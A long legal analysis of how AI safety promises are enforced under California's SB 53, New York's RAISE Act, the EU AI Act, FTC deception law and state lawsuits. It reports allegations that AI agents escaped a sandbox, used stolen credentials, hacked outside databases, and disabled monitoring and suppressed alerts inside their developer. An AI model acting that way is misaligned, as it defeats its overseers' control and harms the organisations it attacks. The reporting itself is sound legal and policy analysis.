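If Northgate is a large frontier developer, it violated SB 53 when it released a model above its bioweapons threshold without the outside test it had promised. The attorney general would not need to show bad faith or harm. If Northgate told the public that it had followed its framework, that might be a second violation, and it would struggle to defend the statement as reasonable when its own staff had recorded the threshold result. The attorney general could demand the redacted number, which Northgate has to keep for five years, and an employee who worked on the evaluation could report the number to him sooner. The two violations would cost Northgate at most $2 million. The hospital that bought the model could not collect any of that money and would have to sue under another law.

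### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban, cut the fines by 90%, and replaced much of the text with provisions modeled on California's law.

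New York kept a few differences from California's law. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. The attorney general brings any lawsuit, but a specialist office might notice that a developer has departed from its framework when a busy attorney general would not.

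| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
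| Who sees the plan | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full, and the public in summary where necessary |

The European AI Act instead requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Following a weak plan is no defence for a provider that has failed to reduce the risk adequately, whereas in California a company that writes a weak plan and follows it has met its duty to comply with the plan.

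Most large developers rely on the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company writes a framework, commits to implementing it, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, the company normally also submits a report explaining why the risk is acceptable.

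The code is voluntary, so breaking a promise in a framework does not automatically violate the AI Act. But the company loses its simplest way of proving that it complied, and the Commission can then ask how else the company has reduced the risk. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

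A European regulator therefore sees more of the plan than Californians do, but the European public may see less. Journalists and advocacy groups in Europe are less likely to spot a broken promise. Qualified consumer organisations can bring collective actions over violations of the AI Act that harm consumers, but they would first have to find the violation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came about six weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the Preparedness Framework. In the system card, OpenAI was more cautious, saying that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards" but had no definitive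 evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

The dispute is about the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for a model rated High in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for protection against malicious users and for safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered the misalignment requirement and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without meeting it.

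OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

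In response, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not show that the new one lacked the ability. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

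Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the relevant documents and that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me." Encode was one of SB 53's three sponsors, so Calvin knows the act well but also has an interest in seeing the state enforce it.

The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the framework, since OpenAI had to explain the condition about autonomy in the system card. If the condition was new, OpenAI arguably made a material modification, and SB 53 requires a company to publish such a change in its framework with a justification. If the system card only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI complied as long as its judgment about the model's autonomy was sound. A court would have to decide how much weight to give a company's account of its own intentions, because SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework.

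The state could also have treated the phrase "activating the associated safeguards" as a misleading statement about compliance, but this claim looks weaker. OpenAI explained in the same system card why it thought the misalignment safeguards were unnecessary. That explanation supports its good faith and makes a careful reader less likely to be misled.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action over the model since. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the episode under "Evading the rules" and argues that companies are also writing the standards by which others judge them. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose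 its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

A similar accusation would be harder to make now because OpenAI has had a separate framework for SB 53 since May 2026. A watchdog would have to find a broken promise in that framework or show that SB 53 also covers the Preparedness Framework.

### The Hugging Face attack and the state's response

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, led to a much larger case. The Associated Press reports that the agents escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from outside systems, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers.

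The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, including agents misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. There can be a good reason for this, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack, but safety then depends entirely on the sandbox and the monitoring.

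OpenAI and others later found similar incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents attacked or entered databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It also alleges that a group of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has yet tested these allegations.

OpenAI may not have had to report most of these incidents under SB 53, even though they were serious. The act's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A hack that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion would usually qualify only if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic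 risk. Breaking out of a sandbox might or might not involve that sort of deception.

A discovery that OpenAI reported in early October looks closer to the definition. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes in his complaint that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If they did this deceptively, and the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days from the discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot check whether it did, because the reports are confidential. The office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest.

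California used an investigation to seek information that was not public. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He has since accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

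Bonta filed suit on 16 November 2026. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which may not violate SB 53 because an internal policy isn't necessarily part of a published framework. SB 53 would also give him only a capped fine, whereas under the older laws he can ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models. He could still use SB 53 to support his unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice.

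The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. The California Department of Justice argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. At a press conference, Bonta compared AI to cars and toys and described the law as simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). If a court accepts this theory, OpenAI could lose even if it followed its framework in full.

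OpenAI says it has responded by publishing detailed technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a system for identifying agents that act against its instructions. A judge could consider these steps when deciding whether a court order against OpenAI is still necessary. They do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public before the attack.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

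OpenAI also made safety commitments to two attorneys general in 2025, when it reorganised its business. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the company needed California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Both states had unusual leverage because their attorneys general supervise charities. In a September 2025 letter that MLex (2025) published, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

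The states let the plan go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions. OpenAI had to keep a Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit's board, with power to review the company's safety practices and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own thresholds for release. When directors of the commercial company decide a safety or security question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

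California put its conditions in a binding agreement with OpenAI, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, which cites Politico (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This solves some of the problems that make ordinary safety policies hard to enforce. OpenAI made the promise to identifiable parties, who gave up their objections in return. OpenAI cannot cancel the promise by posting a new policy on its website, as it can with most of the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general would not have to prove that any consumer had read the promise.

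The conditions mostly concern who makes safety decisions, though, and leave the substance to the committee. The state would have a strong case if OpenAI released a model without letting the committee review it, but much less to enforce if the committee reviewed the evidence and made a poor decision. A power to stop releases also does little about dangerous tests, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The committee's broader role in overseeing safety practices might cover testing, but that role is less specific.

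Private groups cannot enforce the agreement themselves, so some have pressed Bonta to do it. A coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, asked him to examine whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments and whether the nonprofit's oversight was independent enough. It argued that the question was urgent because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give it many more investors with a financial interest in faster releases. The coalition is linked to the Economic Security Project, which belongs to the same network as Economic Security California Action, the sponsor of SB 53. In his November suit, Bonta named the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee OpenAI, as a defendant, but he relied on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rather than on the agreement.

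## Is a broken safety promise consumer deception?

A company that breaks a published safety promise may have deceived consumers, but only if the promise was likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that mattered to them. This is easiest to show for a specific claim on a sales page and much harder for a technical commitment in a safety framework. The states that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in 2026 have mostly challenged what the company told parents and ordinary users.

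### The deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983:

- the company makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice
- this is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances
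- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the statement actually deceived a consumer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments to the agency. It also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, but every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce, and most states let consumers sue too. California has several, including the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, the False Advertising Law and the fraud branch of the Unfair Competition Law. (The other two branches, for unlawful and unfair practices, don't require deception.)

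Penalties under the state laws can also be higher. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million.

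To apply the test to a framework, take Anthropic's statement that its protections against weapons misuse will remain at least as robust over time. Suppose the company quietly removed its classifiers without replacing them. The statement is a representation because Anthropic published it, and a reasonable reader would take it to mean that the protections won't get worse.

Materiality is the difficult part. Someone who pays for Claude to help with spreadsheets gains little from a classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents. The classifier protects strangers, and it may annoy the subscriber by blocking harmless chemistry questions. Anthropic could argue that removing the classifier changed nothing its customers were paying for.

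Some customers do care how a company treats other people, though, and California law recognises this. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a manufacturer had labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although they contained foreign parts. The locks worked just as well, but the state's supreme court let buyers sue if the label had led them to buy. The court noted that a buyer might also care whether a diamond had links to armed conflict. A subscriber who chose Claude because Anthropic seemed more careful than its rivals could make the same argument. The FTC also presumes that a company's explicit claims are material.

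### The privacy-policy cases

The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement on cases against companies that broke voluntary promises. For years no general federal law required a company to have a privacy policy, but the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that published one and ignored it.

The commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) applied this reasoning to the safety commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. It argued that the FTC can act when a company breaks a promise it made to consumers in a privacy policy, blog post or public forum. Many of the commitments were vague or concerned future plans, but some were specific enough to enforce immediately, such as the commitment to test models internally and externally for a list of risks. State attorneys general could bring the same kind of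 case under their own laws.

The closest precedents involve companies that claimed to follow a voluntary code. In 2014 the FTC settled with 14 companies that had falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor, a programme for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Although joining was voluntary, companies could not falsely claim to be members. An AI developer that said it was following its safety framework while ignoring it would be making a similar false claim.

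The FTC brought one of these cases against the hotel chain Wyndham, whose website said it protected customers' data with "industry standard practices" and "commercially reasonable efforts". Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times, and the FTC alleged that basic protections such as firewalls were missing. In 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the deception claim, even though Wyndham's wording was about as vague as much of the language in AI safety frameworks. Wyndham settled the following year.

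Most of the privacy cases ended in settlements, according to the 2023 commentary, so judges have rarely had to decide how far the theory reaches. But a settlement can lead to large fines later. Facebook settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2012 and agreed to an order, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to resolve allegations that it had violated that order. An AI company that settled a deception case could likewise face large fines for breaking a safety promise that was originally voluntary.

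The comparison with privacy policies is weakest on materiality. A privacy policy tells customers what will happen to their own data, so a broken promise clearly matters to them. Most promises in a frontier AI framework concern dangers to the public at large.

### When a safety claim is only puffery

A company accused of breaking a safety promise will often argue that the promise was what courts call puffery, a statement too vague or promotional for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". Courts dismiss deception claims based on puffery.

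Courts can disagree about whether a safety claim is a boast or a statement of fact. Taxi companies sued Uber over advertising that included the phrase "safest ride on the road". In 2015 a federal judge in California let their claim go forward because a reader could take the advertising to mean that an Uber ride was measurably safer than a taxi ride. In 2016 a federal judge in New York dismissed a similar suit, partly because many of Uber's statements described aims and commitments that nobody could prove true or false.

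OpenAI's public statements also range from vague to specific. Its safety page says that safety is "core to our mission", which is probably puffery because no test could prove it false. A promise to halt development at a stated threshold is much more specific. Words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" fall in between, because a company can argue about what they require but would struggle to defend doing nothing.

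The FTC also looks at the "net impression" of a statement, the overall message an ordinary consumer would take from it, so a company can't cancel a reassuring headline with careful wording underneath. This test helps a plaintiff less when the whole message is vague, because "we take safety seriously" gives a consumer no particular belief about what the company does.

### Whether buyers ever see the promise

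Few people read a safety framework before they subscribe to a chatbot. A developer could reasonably argue that it wrote the framework for regulators, researchers and other companies, and that no purchase depended on it.

The defence that few people read safety frameworks is weaker against a government than against a customer. The FTC has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies, which few people read either. But a consumer who sues for deception in California generally has to show that she relied on the statement, which would be hard if she first read the framework after news of the broken promise came out.

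The audience also matters, because when a company directs a statement at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A bank's security team may well read the system card before it connects a model to the bank's records. Ordinary buyers could also rely on the framework if the company used it to sell. If a product announcement said "tested and cleared under our safety framework", a customer could rely on that sentence without reading the framework.

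A customer who reads the framework will also find the company's warning that it may change it. That warning weakens a deception claim, much as it weakens a contract claim. The FTC might still object if the company advertised the promise prominently and put the warning where few people would look.

### Promises that were true when made

Under the traditional law of fraud, a broken promise counts as a false statement only if the person who made it did not intend to keep it when making it. California also lets people sue over a careless misstatement of fact, but not over a careless promise. A developer can therefore argue that it meant to keep its safety promise when it made it and changed its mind later.

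For example, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the company pledged 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future AI systems from turning against people. The state alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, and one of the team's researchers said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest machines with its worst chips. OpenAI later dissolved the team.

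If those figures are right, OpenAI broke its promise badly. To prove traditional fraud, Florida would still need evidence that the company never meant to provide the computing power. An internal budget that set aside 2% in the week of the announcement would be strong evidence, but a decision a year later to move the machines to a more profitable product would not.

Consumer protection law is less forgiving when a company leaves a promise on its website after it has stopped keeping it, as companies often do. New customers are then reading a false description of what the company does, whatever it intended when it first posted the page. In many privacy cases, a company said it did not share customers' data while it was sharing the data, and the FTC didn't need to know what the company had intended when it drafted the policy.

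A developer can usually avoid this problem by amending its framework before it changes its conduct, but existing customers may still object. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning. The company had promised not to share customers' information, changed its policy, and then rented out information it had already collected. A subscriber who paid for a year of service because of a safety promise could try a similar argument, though she gave the company money rather than data and could normally cancel.

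### What the FTC is doing in 2026

The FTC has become more cautious about acting against AI companies, though it still says it will pursue deception. Its treatment of Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, shows the limits of what it will now pursue.

In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of offering a tool that could produce large numbers of fake customer reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order banning it from providing such a service. A year later the agency cancelled the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* said that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The agency had not alleged that anyone published the reviews, or that Rytr knew its customers would use them to deceive people. The commissioners added that the order "unduly burdens AI innovation", a kind of burden that a White House plan had told them to avoid.

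The FTC's case against Rytr was about what customers might do with its product, not a broken promise, so the reversal leaves the privacy-policy theory intact. The commissioners also said they would continue to hold companies accountable when they "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". They cited DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. But the FTC's reasoning would make it harder to argue that releasing a powerful model is an unfair practice just because somebody could misuse it.

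In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader theory of deception, for a different purpose, in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for public comment until 31 July. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have marketed their products, explicitly and implicitly, as tools that try to give the best answer possible. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal, such as correcting what its developers see as historical injustices, may therefore be deceiving its users. Ordinary mistakes, known as hallucinations, don't count as deception. The company can protect itself by disclosing the goal, but not in fine print or terms of service.

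The FTC also argues that this theory can override some state AI laws, and that argument has attracted most of the attention. How little the FTC requires to find a representation is more relevant to safety promises. If a company promises accuracy by selling a useful chatbot, it surely makes a representation when it publishes a document saying which models it will not release. A state attorney general could quote the FTC's reasoning to a judge.

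The proposal would not bind a court. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the agency does not identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". The two commissioners who approved the proposal, both Republicans, were acting on a presidential order. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the FTC to follow the president's priorities more closely now that he can remove commissioners at will. The FTC has just cancelled an order on the grounds that it burdened AI innovation, so it seems unlikely to start policing safety frameworks. For now, the states are more likely to do so.

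### The state suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking to hold him personally liable. Florida opens its 83-page complaint with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which says "Built with safety in mind", and then disputes that claim, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

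On its own, that slogan is probably puffery. Florida tries to give it a more definite meaning by comparing it with how the controls work. It alleges that a child can use ChatGPT without linking the account to a parent's, that linked parents receive alerts only in "limited situations", and that the free version does nothing to verify a user's age. A parent who saw the page could plausibly have expected stronger controls. Florida also cites OpenAI's LinkedIn posts about keeping teenagers safe and advertisements that it says don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

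Florida cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework much later in the complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, replaced months of safety testing with one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It adds that the framework required extensive evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems, and that members of the preparedness team later called the testing "squeezed".

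This is the closest Florida comes to alleging that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, and OpenAI has a good answer to it. The requirement, as Florida describes it, covered high-risk systems, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as medium risk. But Florida doesn't need to win that argument, because it uses the episode mainly to show that OpenAI knew about the dangers and released the model anyway. Its first claim is for unfair practices, including selling a dangerous product without adequate testing, and it could win that claim without showing that any consumer had heard of the framework.

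Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while it harms people.

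These suits concern injuries to users and the people around them, so materiality is much easier to prove than it would be for a promise about bioweapons. A parent choosing a chatbot for a 14-year-old cares whether it discusses suicide methods. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the same strategy had already won $942 million from Meta, and that the states sued OpenAI after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

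The states suing OpenAI are asking for product changes, civil penalties and damages, and some also want to use consumer law to address frontier risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that these states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge may question how that restriction relates to misleading parents. Courts usually try to match an order to the violation, and a company can correct a misleading safety claim without stopping its research.

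OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features it has offered since August. It acknowledged that no system can be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. New features may persuade a judge that the company needs less supervision, but they don't show that its earlier statements were accurate.

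California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack is closer to a case about a safety plan, because Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misdescribed its controls on experimental models. He will have to show that those statements were likely to mislead the public.

### A claim that survived

Deception is much easier to plead when the claim contains a number, as a lawsuit over Anthropic's subscriptions shows. Anthropic sold its Claude Pro plan for $17 to $20 a month and two Max plans for $100 and $200. It advertised the Max plans as providing "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith sued on behalf of Max subscribers, alleging that subscribers got much less usage than advertised.

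Anthropic provided five or 20 times as much usage as Pro in each five-hour session, but its weekly limits did not rise in proportion. The plaintiffs calculated that for one model, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times as much weekly usage as Pro and the $200 plan gave six times as much. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that Anthropic argued it had "never promised" fixed usage rates.

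Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the main claims go forward on 6 November 2026. In his ruling (Justia, *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*), he asked whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Customers pay by the month, so they could plausibly expect five or 20 times the usage over a month. He noted that courts rarely dismiss such claims at this stage, because whether an advertisement is deceptive is usually a question of fact.

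Anthropic had explained the limits elsewhere on its website, but the judge observed that the explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". That observation helps consumers who see a bold claim and miss the qualification, but an AI company could also use it against a plaintiff in a safety case. If customers can't be expected to follow two links to find a product's limits, it is hard to assume that they followed several links to a safety framework and chose the product because of it.

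The judge allowed the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to proceed but dismissed those under the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026). He gave the plaintiffs permission to amend them. He also dismissed Kahn's claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Smith's claim under that law survived.

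Most of the difficulties with a safety promise don't apply to the usage claim. It appeared where customers chose a plan and described what they would get for their money. Customers could compare it with the limits on their accounts and see that the numbers might not match, without access to Anthropic's internal records.

### Northgate and the hospital

Northgate's promise to have an outside organisation test the safeguards of any model above its bioweapons threshold is too specific to be puffery. The company might say it intended to keep the promise when it published the framework. But the promise was still on its website the day it released the model, so anyone who read it then would have had a false idea of how Northgate decided what to release.

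The redaction makes this worse. A careful reader could see that no outsider had tested the safeguards. If she trusted the framework, she would conclude that the model was below the threshold, because Northgate would not have released it otherwise. Northgate knew this was wrong and had redacted the one number that would have shown her the mistake. A court could treat that as an implied false statement even if every sentence in the risk report was true.

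The hospital has the best evidence that the promise mattered, particularly if its purchasing committee wrote down that outside testing was a reason to choose Northgate. But it bought the model for its business, so it could not use the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. It could sue for misrepresentation, but would have to show that it relied on the promise and lost something as a result, such as the extra money it paid for Northgate's model over a cheaper one. The Act does cover a person who subscribed to Northgate's chatbot for recipes, but she probably never read the framework and would have subscribed anyway.

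The attorney general can demand the threshold result, show that the public statement was likely to mislead the people who read it, and ask for penalties without proving that anyone relied on it. His case would be much simpler if Northgate's sales team had copied the promise onto the product page as "independently tested for biosecurity".

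## Can advocacy groups sue when no one has been hurt yet?

In California, an advocacy group can sometimes sue to stop a dangerous business practice before it injures the public, but only if the group itself has lost money or property because of the practice. Four nonprofits are relying on this rule in a suit against five AI developers. They have a fair chance of showing such a loss, but a much smaller chance of getting the court order they want to stop the companies from building more capable models.

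### What the nonprofits allege

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which separately prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

The groups sue under the unlawful and unfair branches, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The fraud branch would fit their case poorly because they believe the companies' warnings about the danger. After describing those warnings, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

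Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

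The groups also argue that these practices create a public nuisance. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they are asking for an order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most capable ones on the day of filing. The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable AI.

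### Admissions of danger instead of broken promises

None of the five practices is a failure to follow a published safety plan. The groups instead quote the companies and their leaders to show that both knew of the danger. They cite a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

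A company accused of breaking its safety plan can respond that it followed the plan. That defense would not help here, because the groups say the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. But the groups' case is harder to prove than a broken promise. Because they don't allege that a company broke its own rule, they have to persuade a judge that building the technology is wrongful in itself.

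Some of these quotations are stronger evidence than others. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he wrote it months before he helped found OpenAI, so the company can deny he was speaking for it. Amodei's 25% covers the future of AI in general, including what other developers and governments do. Anthropic itself wrote the warning about insurance, but in a document meant to tell investors what could go wrong. A judge could accept that all these statements were sincere and still want evidence about particular models.

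The groups have some of that evidence. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent Philadelphia police a false report and got around a paywall protecting Georgia's vote-count data. So some organisations may already have been harmed, but the four plaintiffs are not among them. The press reports the groups cite for these incidents concern OpenAI and Anthropic, so the other three defendants may argue the examples prove nothing about them.

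Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial, but he objects that the groups treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. He points out that nobody can perfectly predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, yet people manage their risks well enough to use them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because regulators have to approve an airliner design or a new drug before a company can sell it.

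### How the UCL borrows other laws

California courts say the unlawful branch "borrows" other laws because it makes a violation of one a separate wrong that a plaintiff can sue over.

Public nuisance is an obvious law to use against a danger to the community. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, including anything that is harmful to health or obstructs the free use of property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people. The groups' allegations follow this definition closely. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

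A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured her in a different way from everyone else. The groups may be able to avoid that requirement by suing under the UCL. The companies will probably reply that a plaintiff should not escape a limit on nuisance claims by giving the claim another name.

A group that wanted to enforce a safety plan would more naturally borrow SB 53 as the basis for its claim. The companies could argue that SB 53 rules out private enforcement because only the attorney general can seek fines under it. Three California Supreme Court decisions bear on this question, though none concerns AI.

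In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a private corporation sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The criminal law against those sales did not let private parties sue, but the court allowed the suit because California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) gave them a separate right to sue.

In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers alleged that the bank had not disclosed fee increases in the way the federal Truth in Savings Act required. Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under that act. The court still allowed a UCL claim, reasoning that Congress had left state laws like the UCL in place.

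The third decision, *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), set a limit on UCL claims. Yanting Zhang sued her insurer over its handling of a fire claim. The court had previously held that private parties could not sue under California's Unfair Insurance Practices Act, and it would not let her use the UCL to get around that ruling. But her UCL claim could continue because she alleged conduct, including false advertising, that other laws also prohibited.

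SB 53 looks more like the banking law in *Rose* than the insurance law in *Zhang*, because it preserves remedies under existing law, which includes the UCL. The legislature has also expressly prevented borrowing in another statute. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 said that nothing in the act could serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no similar sentence.

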